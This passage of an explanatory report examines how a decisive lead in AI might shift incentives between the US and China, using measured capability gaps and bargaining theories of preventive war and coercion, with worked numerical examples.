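# How a decisive lead in AI would change incentives and bargaining among rivals

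## What a decisive lead would be, and how far apart the rivals are

A decisive strategic advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lead so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Nobody holds such a lead today, and specialists disagree about whether anybody could. But companies and governments in the United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and the prospect of one side becoming dominant would affect its rivals well before it happened. If one side were about to become dominant, the others could wait and hope to catch up, bargain while they still had something to offer, copy or steal the leader's work, or attack while an attack could still succeed. The choice depends heavily on how large the lead is and whether it grows or shrinks with time.

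### What would make a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the debate about AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant an edge in technology and other resources big enough to let one actor take over the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition from forthcoming work by a researcher named Coates. The holder must get its way "across all levers of power" and be able to keep doing so indefinitely. Military superiority would not qualify if a rival could offset it by economic means, or if it lasted only five years. Coates concludes that even an actor that alone had very powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

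Most AI leads reported in the news are far smaller than a decisive one. A lead of some months means the follower will match the leader's current AI later in the year. A company with a commercial lead has more customers and revenue, but its rivals' models may be nearly as good. Even reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that matches humans on most cognitive tasks, might not give a state a decisive lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by using it to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. For example, a state that needs five years to re-equip its army would gain little from a six-month lead.

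The strict definition also includes a condition about retaliation, drawn from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. It is most robust when a state has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. As long as a rival has such forces, nobody can dictate to it on matters of survival, however good their AI is. Patell and Guest therefore hold that a decisive advantage requires its holder to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. They think this would mean meeting several demanding technical conditions, and whether AI could meet them is a separate dispute.

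A rival that expects to lose its protection may consider striking first. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a government bombs a half-built weapons plant. A pre-emptive attack answers an assault thought to be imminent, as when a government fires because it sees the enemy fuelling missiles. An attack driven by fear of a decisive lead in AI would be mainly preventive, since the follower worries about what the leader will be able to do some years from now. Patell and Guest stress that this fear can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. A foreign government may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course for one and whether it would use one to destroy its adversaries, and may still judge the risk too great to do nothing.

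### Who is competing

The leading American developers are the private companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and smaller ones such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, while Chinese officials emphasise the spread of AI through the economy. But US intelligence agencies concluded in a 2025 assessment, cited by the law and policy journal Just Security, that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. According to CNAS, AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese developers in the way it guides Silicon Valley.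 Other states host data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and Britain tests both countries' models.

Patell and Guest give reasons why a foreign government may feel threatened by a company's lead in AI, even though the company has no army. The US government can buy what the companies make, and it has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards with a ceiling of $200 million. War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, describes the American advantage in frontier models (the most capable ones) as something the military relies on. Washington might also form closer ties with the companies in future. And a rival may believe in close ties that do not exist. After the Google subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state. That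 belief affects a government's decision to attack or negotiate more than the company's legal status does.

### How large the leads are

One common method measures the gap in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It also uses the index to compare "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with "closed" models, which developers keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. The British government's AI Security Institute estimates the gap in hacking skill, the ability of most direct military interest, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch's Alexander Barry does so in *Open-weight AI models are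 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Another method is to compare rivals' scores on the same day. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence on the LiveBench test, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives one from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's figure and adjusts it for unreleased models.

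| Comparison | Gap | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind US models, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023; lowest 4, highest 14 | Epoch AI, models to December 2025 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, models to May 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 through most of 2025 | UK AISI, July 2026 |
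| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry, November 2026 |
| Best Chinese against best US model, LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4, about 3% | Mint, October 2026 |
| Best Chinese against best US model, Intelligence Index | 47 against 65 | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 |
| Chinese behind US models, with unreleased models counted | 6 to 7 months, plus about 2 | ChinaTalk, December 2026 |

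The figures in months agree fairly well, but the percentages range from 3% on one test in October to about 28% on another in November. The two tests compared different models, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that hurt the Chinese entries, but the larger problem is that a percentage gap depends on the test. Where the best models already score above 80 out of 100, there is little room for their scores to differ. The same caution applies to the 2.7% gap that the Stanford AI Index reports on Arena, a ranking by users' votes, because Arena's rating scale has no natural zero. Months are the better unit for judging what a follower can expect from waiting.

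Harder tests tend to show a wider gap. Moonshot claimed that its model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested that claim for hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest US models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the US models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The testers used a small set of tasks, switched off the US models' safeguards and put no defenders on the network. Chris McGuire of the Council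 on Foreign Relations (CFR) summed up the government assessment as showing a lag of about six months.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on the pace of progress. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a follower six and a half months behind can complete tasks about a third as long as those the leader can. This gap is a real handicap for the follower, but it falls far short of the strict definition of a decisive advantage.

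The participants disagree about the size of the lead, and their estimates reflect their interests. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI chief, spoke in June of a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and he has used the figure to argue that every month counts. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts the gap at two to three months, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc đang thu hẹp khoảng cách về AI với Mỹ*. A government that accepts Zhang's estimate has good reason to be patient, while one that accepts ChinaTalk's and fears that the gap is growing has less.

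### Whether leads compound or erode

The argument that a lead would compound depends on AI speeding up AI research. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are beginning to use their best models to train the next ones. Many in the industry believe that the first company to master this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could pull so far ahead that nobody would catch it. Because AI research is largely software work, a model that writes better code helps build a better successor, and a small head start would widen with each generation.

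American companies hold roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, cited by ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Better models earn more revenue, which companies can use to buy more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese factories cannot easily make up the shortfall in chips because the US restricts exports of chipmaking equipment and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

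IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself yield a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is only about half that. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, which it estimates shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence for that estimate is thin, and much of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments, but the volume of copying is large. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese firms that it accused of distillation; in September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone.

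ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind another rider. A follower can adopt methods that the leader has already paid to test, and can buy training material months later for a fraction of the price. It can also learn from published research or from theft. Chinese laboratories also get around chip controls. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand on banned American chips. Anthropic likewise attributes Chinese laboratories' ability to stay close to talent, loopholes and copying, but it sells the models being copied and wants tighter controls. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, gives more credit to Chinese engineers' skill in getting the most from the hardware they have. That skill is real, but it does not explain why laboratories with few chips should innovate faster than laboratories with many,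 and the techniques that Chinese laboratories publish also help American ones.

In the autumn of 2026 the leaders began to close these channels. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures are the companies' own, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Washington meanwhile tightened its rules on renting chips abroad, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months. That estimate relies partly on Barry's figure, which covers only hacking, so a wider gap is plausible but not established.

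The record so far partly supports the view that leads erode, since followers have stayed within about a year of the leader, though they have not passed it. In scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 7.7 points at the end of December 2025 and by almost exactly as much at the end of April, although each score is uncertain by several points. But this record is a weak test of the argument that leads compound, because companies have only just begun to delegate research to their models. ChinaTalk's finding that Chinese firms are closest to the frontier in coding also complicates both arguments, because coding is the skill that would drive self-improvement. The firms got there largely by copying American models that anyone could pay to use. A company that kept its best model for its own research would cut off most of that copying, though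 not espionage or the movement of ideas, and would give up the sales that pay for its chips.

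## How an expected shift in power makes agreement fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rivals who could foresee its outcome would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Political scientists have long asked why rational leaders ever go to war. One answer is that a rival is about to become much stronger. This is the main theoretical reason to think that a bid for a decisive lead in AI could provoke an attack.

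### Why a deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon framed the problem the way most later work does. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, such as territory. The stronger state would have an 80% chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. On average, war is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to the stronger state and 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to the weaker one.

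The stronger state does better than war with any split that gives it more than 70. The weaker state does better with any split that leaves it more than 10, so the stronger state must get less than 90. Both sides therefore prefer any split between 70 and 90 to war. This bargaining range is 20 wide, which is the sum of the two sides' war costs. In general, if the whole prize is worth 1, the stronger state wins with probability p, and the war costs are a for the stronger state and b for the weaker, the range runs from p − a to p + b.

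Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. The two sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they can divide the prize as finely as they like, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning, so the same physical damage counts as a low cost when survival is at stake and a high cost when the quarrel is over a fishing ground.

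A larger imbalance of power shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, but does not eliminate it. If the stronger state had a 95% chance of victory, it would insist on at least 85, and the weaker state would accept even nothing, since war would be worth −5 to it. The peace would be harsh, but neither side would have a reason to fight. So a rival's superiority does not by itself explain an attack.

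### Three explanations for war

Fearon offers three reasons why two rational states might still fail to settle within the range. The most familiar is private information. Suppose the weaker state has a secret weapon and believes its chance of victory is 50%. It now insists on at least 40, the stronger state still insists on 70, and no split of 100 satisfies both. The two could in principle share what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, so neither can believe the other. Revealing an advantage can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Japan was willing to compromise with Russia, whose leaders underrated the Japanese forces. Japan could not correct them by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have helped Russia counter the plan.

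Some wars do not fit this explanation. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that after a few years of civil war both sides usually know each other's strength well, yet keep fighting. In the 1930s Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Fearon himself knew of no clear case in which a rival's refusal to back down led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances in a war.

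Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. Two states may both prefer some settlement to fighting, but one will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce the deal. The other state expects this and refuses. A large advantage from striking first creates one such problem. Suppose the stronger state in the example above has a 92% chance of winning if it attacks by surprise and a 68% chance if its rival does. It must then receive at least 82 to give up its chance of surprise, but the rival will give it no more than 78. Fearon doubts that this alone starts many wars, since the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

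Some prizes may be impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this explanation for war the least convincing, because states can trade one issue against another, pay compensation or draw lots. Powell counts indivisible stakes as another commitment problem. If the two states held a lottery giving the stronger one an 80% chance of the whole prize, the expected shares would be 80 and 20, compared with 70 and 10 from war. Both should prefer the lottery, but the loser could refuse the result and fight anyway.

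### A worked example

An expected shift in power creates the commitment problem that matters most for AI. The following example uses Fearon's version of the bargaining, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It assumes that:

- The prize yields 1 a year for ever. Both sides value each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 today.
- Each year the rising side proposes how to split that year's yield, and the declining side accepts or goes to war. The rising side cannot hand over more than the year's yield, and it cannot bind itself about later years.
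- The winner of a war takes every later yield, starting with that year's, and the loser gets nothing. War costs the declining side a single amount c, on the same scale as the 10.
- The rising side would win a war this year with a probability of 50%, and a war in any later year with a probability of 90%.
- Both sides know all this and care only about their average result.

If the declining side fights this year, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − c, or 5 − c. If it waits until next year, a war will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − c, or 1 − c. Once war costs it 1 or more, fighting next year gains it nothing, and the rising side can demand the entire yield from then on. Peace therefore offers the declining side at most 1 this year and nothing afterwards. It fights if 5 − c is greater than 1, which means if war costs it less than 4. (Below a cost of 1 it could hold on to a small share of later yields, but the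 share would be too small to change its decision.)

Suppose each side loses 2 by fighting, and attacking now is worth 3 to the declining side. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, so both would prefer it to war. The declining side could get the same 3 without fighting from a smaller share, made up of the whole of this year's yield and about 22% of every later one. The rising side would keep 7, compared with the 3 it could expect from war, so it would gladly promise this. But next year a war will be worth −1 to the declining side, so it will not fight for its 22%, and the rising side will have no reason to keep handing it over. The declining side knows this today, so it attacks, and both end up worse off than under an even split.

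Neither side in this example is misinformed, and the result does not depend on either being aggressive. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. He also notes that the declining side has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself now to fight next year rather than give in, the rising side would have to keep making concessions and the declining side would not need to attack today.

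Fearon's published condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor (0.9 here) and p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of victory now and later. The formula assumes the later demand stays below the whole prize. Here the demand reaches the whole prize once war costs more than 1, so the correct test is to compare 5 − c directly with 1.

Agreement also fails because the rising side can hand over only so much now. With a war cost of 2, it needs to transfer goods worth 3 this year but has only 1. If it could borrow the other 2 against its future income, it could buy peace. Handing over territory, money or technology that the declining side could keep would have the same effect.

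### How much depends on who makes the offers and how fast power shifts

Powell derives a general rule that bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the value the two sides save by not fighting. Power here means what each side could secure for itself by force. The rule also covers surprise attacks, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

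Peace is easier in Powell's model of preventive war because the declining side makes the offers. With the same numbers and a war that costs each side c, the rising side could secure 9 − c by fighting next year, so the declining side can offer it exactly that and keep 1 + c. Including all of this year's yield, peace is then worth 1 + 0.9(1 + c) to the declining side. It fights only if 5 − c exceeds this, which happens when c is below about 1.6 rather than 4, because the declining side now keeps the savings from avoiding war. The danger of war is thus greatest when the rising side can dictate terms.

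Powell also gives a version in which war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize. If both sides are patient enough, a shift of D in the probability of victory leads to war when D(1 − d) is greater than d. With a shift of 40 percentage points, the declining side fights unless war would destroy at least about 29% of the prize. With a shift of 10 points, destruction of about 9% is enough to prevent war.

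The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose that, under Fearon's rules with a war cost of 2, the rising side's chance of victory climbs from 50% to 90% by five points a year instead of all at once. The rising side can now keep the peace by giving the declining side 75% of the first year's yield, 70% of the second year's and so on down to 50% in the sixth year. After that the declining side gets nothing, but it is too weak to gain by fighting. It ends up as weak as in the sudden case, but it loses so little in any one year that its rival can always compensate it from that year's yield.

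How well this theory applies to AI depends partly on whether leads compound or erode, which is disputed. If a leader stays some months ahead and its rivals keep pace, they have little shift in power to fear. If the lead compounds, the follower may face something closer to a sudden jump in power. The danger to agreement also depends on how quickly a technical lead turns into bargaining power, which could take longer than progress in the laboratory suggests.

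### When the shift is only a possibility

No government knows whether a rival's AI programme will make it dominant. The example can include this doubt by supposing that the shift to 90% comes next year with probability q, and that the odds otherwise stay at 50% for good. Both sides learn which at the start of next year. If there is no shift, the rising side still makes the offers, so it gives the declining side just enough to match the value of war, 5 − c. When war costs between 1 and 5, waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × (5 − c) to the declining side. It attacks if war, worth 5 − c, is worth more than waiting.

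| Cost of war to the declining side | Value of attacking now | Attacks if the chance of the shift exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 17% |
| 2 | 3 | about 26% |
| 3 | 2 | about 44% |
| 4 | 1 | never |

At a cost of 2, an attack is rational even though the feared shift will probably not happen, so the declining side would often fight for nothing. Below the threshold, suspicion still increases how much the rising side must concede to avoid an attack. It must give up 30% of the first year's yield when there is no risk of a shift, 57% when the risk is 10%, and 84% when it is 20%. Above 26%, even the whole yield is not enough.

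Uncertainty about a shift in power can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a study of how states estimate future power from past and present capabilities, finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than models predict when they assume everyone foresees the shift. The table is consistent with this, since a state that would certainly attack if it knew the shift was coming holds back when it thinks the chance of a shift is 20%.

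### Why an AI lead is a hard case

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and argues that it would worsen both the information problem and the commitment problem. Satellites can photograph tanks and measure the size of data centres, but they cannot show which algorithms are running inside. Rivals will know even less about each other's AI if developers keep their best models for internal use, though spies inside a rival's leading project could narrow the gap.

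Delaney considers the commitment problem more serious. States keep treaties partly because other countries respond to violations by cutting trade and military cooperation, which is a modest penalty. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be immune to such penalties, whatever it had promised. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about rising states in general: both sides would like a guarantee, but both know it would be worthless once one of them is dominant.

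A follower therefore has to fear how the leader might use its AI, rather than the AI itself. Delaney suggests that if the leader could guarantee to share the economic gains and leave other countries alone, its rivals would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. Without such a guarantee, he argues, they could have a strong self-interested case for a preventive war (he calls it pre-emptive).

His conclusion relies heavily on his estimate that a country alone in developing superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. One reader who commented on the essay put the chance below 10%, because completely disabling a rival's nuclear forces would be so hard. Another expected governments to see advanced AI as a commercial product whose military uses spread gradually, much as those of computers did. These are personal judgements not based on measurements, but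 the worked example shows how much the result depends on them. Suppose a follower sees a 50% chance that its rival will reach superintelligence alone. If that would give the rival a 50% chance of a decisive advantage, the overall chance of the feared shift is 25%, just under the threshold for attack at a war cost of 2. With the first reader's estimate, the overall chance is less than 5%, too low to justify an attack even at the lowest war cost in the table.

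In the example, a war cost of 4 means losing 40% of everything at stake, for ever. A general war between nuclear powers would exceed that by almost any estimate, and the theory then predicts a bitter peace. An attack on a few data centres might cost much less, but it would also achieve less. The example assumes that the winner settles the dispute permanently, whereas a damaged laboratory can be rebuilt, perhaps in a better protected place.

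Computing hardware is also hard to bargain over, because a government that lets a rival buy advanced AI chips may strengthen it in later disputes. Fearon describes a similar problem with prizes that are themselves sources of power, such as high ground on a border. A state that gives them up will be weaker in the next round of talks. In his example, Finland refused in 1939 to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Compromise is still possible, since Powell shows that the two sides can keep adjusting without war when each concession shifts power only slightly. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession raises the recipient's probability of victory by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If d is 20%, that is 25 percentage points. A shipment of chips is unlikely to shift power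 that much unless the buyer is close to a threshold at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

The leader may also have a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three AGI scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

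The bargaining model offers one reason why this could be so. A leader with a monopoly makes its choice while it is strong, and it expects to decline as soon as its rivals catch up. In the reversed example, a leader with a 90% chance of victory expects to fall to 50% next year. Attacking now is worth 9 − c to it. If the rising follower makes the offers, the leader would fight at any cost below 8, which is twice the follower's threshold in the original example. Under Powell's rules, the gap nearly disappears, with thresholds of about 1.8 for the leader and 1.6 for the follower if war costs both sides the same. The leader's threshold is higher in both versions, but the model gives only weak support for a large difference.

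### States are not single minds

Fearon and most of his successors treat a state as one person who calculates correctly. Real governments contain factions, leaders misjudge their rivals, and the people who order a war seldom suffer the harm it does. This simplification is even more doubtful for AI, because private companies do most of the work and a government may not control them. Fearon accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics cause wars, but he argues that an analyst has to know what rational states would do before working out how much other causes contribute.

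Powell shows that the theory can include factions, and that they can make war more likely. Suppose a ruling group keeps 80% of whatever its state obtains while it is in power and gets 20% after losing power. In peacetime it has an even chance of staying in office, but a victorious war would raise this to 90%. The state has an 80% chance of winning a war over a prize of 100, and fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize. War is then worth about 53 to the ruling group, while peace is worth at most 50, even if the rival hands over the whole prize. The group therefore prefers war, although the country as a whole could do better by negotiating.

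Agreement again fails because a promise would be broken, this time inside the country. The other factions would gain from peace and could compensate the rulers, but once in power they would have no reason to do so. The same logic could apply to a government that expected to lose office if a foreign rival won the AI race, or to gain from being seen to stop that rival.

Powell identifies the burden of staying armed as another route to war. Even if power is not shifting, each side may have to spend part of every year's yield to deter the other. In the terms of the worked example, spending 0.3 a year forever totals 3, so a war that cost 2 and removed the need for arms would look cheaper. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the expense of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or dictatorship. An AI race that required ever larger spending just to stay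 level would create a similar pressure, even with no prospect of either side pulling ahead.

### Power shifts that states choose

In the basic model, the rising side grows stronger without choosing to. An AI lead, however, comes from decisions to build data centres, buy chips and train models. A rival can threaten to attack if those plans go ahead, and the threat may persuade the leading side to change them.

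*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a military build-up as a state's choice to make an investment that is costly now and pays off later, which leaves its rival time to respond. In the model, if the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace always prevails, however large the potential shift in power, because the threat of preventive war deters the build-up. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete it before the rival can respond. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

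The worked example shows the temptation to build in secret if we assume that war costs each side 2, the build-up costs nothing, and the odds stay even unless the rising side builds. If the rising side refrains, it keeps 70% of the yield each year, worth 7 in all. If it builds openly, the other side attacks and the rising side can expect only 3. If it builds in secret and is not caught, it gets 70% of the yield this year and all of it afterwards, worth 9.7. A state that is refraining would like to prove it, but its assurances are not proof, because a state building in secret would give the same ones.

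*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) uses the theory to explain the American invasion of 2003. American leaders feared that Iraq was secretly developing nuclear weapons, which would have made it impossible to remove Saddam Hussein by force. They expected to defeat a non-nuclear Iraq easily, as they had in 1991. The attacks of September 2001 made them less confident that their intelligence services would detect a threat in time, and UN inspections were inconclusive. The United States invaded, and then learned that Iraq had no such weapons. It did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme, because North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons. Those weapons already helped deter an attack, so nuclear weapons would have made less difference than in Iraq.

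The political scientist David Lake objects that this gives the leaders too much credit. In his view, Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programme, and Saddam underestimated how determined the Americans were. He also argues that hidden information and unenforceable promises are always present in world politics, so they cannot explain why one country was invaded and another was not.

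Debs and Monteiro answer the second complaint well. The problems are always present, but their severity varies, and war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the feared shift grows relative to the losses from attacking. Their answer to the first complaint is weaker, because they concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much. The theory has the same gap when applied to AI. It takes as given what each government believes a lead would bring, and those beliefs are the main subject of dispute.

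The result about visible investment also has limits when applied to AI. The threat of attack has to be believable, which in the worked example requires a war cost below 4. The leader must also be able to stop investing. A nuclear weapons programme has little use apart from weapons, but a large data centre also serves paying customers, so halting it means giving up income. An inspector who finds one also learns little about its purpose.

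More openness does not always make peace more likely. It helps both sides if the leader can still be persuaded to stop, because the follower can issue a threat in time and does not have to act on suspicion. But if the shift is already under way and nobody can halt it, better information may convince the follower that it must act now. Delaney favours more transparency on balance but acknowledges that learning about a rival's progress might make a country more alarmed.

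*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. On that view, a fast and unpunishable shift in AI power would make an attack more likely, but even an analyst who knew every number in the model could not predict whether or when one would happen.

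## Demands for everything, and what follows when no rival can check the leader

A state or company far ahead in AI might demand that its rivals give up the contest altogether, not just concede a larger share of whatever is in dispute. A total demand, such as unconditional surrender or permanent subordination, leaves the other side nothing it values. Bargaining theory offers a simple test of when a rival will accept such a demand, and reasons why a much stronger side may still end up in a fight.

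### When a rival gives up everything

In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, a side told to hand over all of it gets nothing if it yields. It therefore yields only if its expected winnings from war, which are 100 times its chance of winning, are no more than its cost of war. If that cost is 10, a side with a 20% chance of winning fights because it expects to win 20, while a side with a 5% chance yields because it expects to win only 5.

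In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the political scientist Todd Sechser applies this reasoning to threats of every size. The target accepts any demand that leaves it at least what it could expect from war, so the target with a 20% chance of winning and war losses of 10 will surrender up to 90 of the 100 at stake. A leader that knows this demands 90 and gets it. Demanding all 100 would start a war worth at most 80 to the leader. A rational leader with full information therefore never demands everything from a rival that would refuse.

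Leaders do not have full information. Suppose the target has a 20% chance of winning, war would cost the leader 10, and the leader cannot tell whether it would cost the target 10 or 20. Faced with a demand for everything, a target with the higher cost would surrender, but one with the lower cost would fight. The leader can demand 90 and be sure of getting it, or demand all 100 and risk war. Demanding 100 is better on average if the chance that the target has the lower cost is below one third.

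Greater strength makes such gambles more attractive, because Sechser assumes that a stronger coercer loses less in a war and inflicts more. Suppose a leader has a 50% chance of victory and a war cost of 10, and its target's cost is either 10 (a tough target) or 20. The leader makes the riskier demand if the chance of a tough target is below 33%. If its chance of victory rises to 60%, its cost falls to 5 and the target's possible costs rise to 15 and 30, it accepts a risk of up to 43%. If every level of risk is equally likely beforehand, refusals rise from under 6% of cases to over 9%. The effect ends once even a tough target would do worse by fighting than by giving up everything, because then no target refuses. In this model, a leader is most likely to overreach while its lead is growing but not yet decisive.

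The target's idea of "everything" may also differ from the leader's. In *On Death Ground*, a study of great powers' threats against weak states, Haun (2010) argues that a target will probably resist if conceding endangers the state, its regime or the person in charge. A demand that looks moderate from abroad can therefore amount to a demand for everything if the ruler expects a coup after accepting it. Haun adds that stronger states sometimes make demands they want refused, because a refusal gives them a justification for the war they prefer. A rival that suspects the leader of doing this has little reason to negotiate.

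### Why the first concession may not be the last

A target also has to consider the next demand, which Sechser models as a possible second dispute over another prize. A target with high war costs has a reason to refuse terms it would otherwise accept, because accepting reveals its weakness and invites a larger demand next time. In the example with costs of 10 or 20 and a 20% chance of winning, the weaker target would surrender all 100 in a one-off dispute. If a second dispute of the same size is certain, and the target cares about the future as much as the present, it will surrender no more than 90. If the second dispute has a 50% chance, the limit is 95.

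In 1939 Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would concede. At one meeting they pointed to an island on a map and repeatedly asked whether the Finns might give it up. Stalin thought the Finns would not dare to resist. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more land than he had first demanded.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a coercer could avoid such failures by compensating the target for the damage to its reputation, through side payments or a smaller demand. But strong states are more likely to underestimate that damage and offer too little, so their strength can make their threats less effective.

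Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler explanation that does not depend on reputation. The target may expect further demands whether or not it concedes, in which case it gains nothing by conceding. Power makes a challenger's threats more believable but its promise to demand nothing more less so, because it risks little by breaking that promise.

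The promise matters more as the demand grows. Suppose 100 is at stake, war is worth 10 to the target, and complying would leave it too weak to fight later. If the leader demands 50, the target keeps 50 if the promise holds and nothing if it fails, so it should comply if it thinks the promise has more than a 20% chance of holding. If the leader demands 80, that threshold rises to 50%. If the leader demands 90, the target has to be certain the promise will hold.

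Cebul and his co-authors tested the argument in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans. The participants read about an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. When the story described China as militarily superior in the region, participants found its threat more believable and its assurance less so. When China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam, participants were about 13% less willing to resist. Overall, a stronger China still met less resistance, because its power strengthened its threats more than it weakened its assurances. The story concerned a few islands, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to a demand that threatened their country's survival.

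Haun thinks that scholars overstate the problem of broken promises. He argues that great powers have largely overcome it in disputes with weak states by forming coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, exchanging concessions step by step and making it politically easier at home for the weak state's rulers to concede. This is a fair objection where the stronger state still has peers, but a decisive lead in AI would leave no other great power able to hold the leader to its word.

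Resisting a demand is not always the target's best choice. Treisman (2004) argues that the common presumption against appeasement is far too strong, and in Sechser's model even a tough target accepts a small enough demand.

### Why distrust leads states to seek total victory

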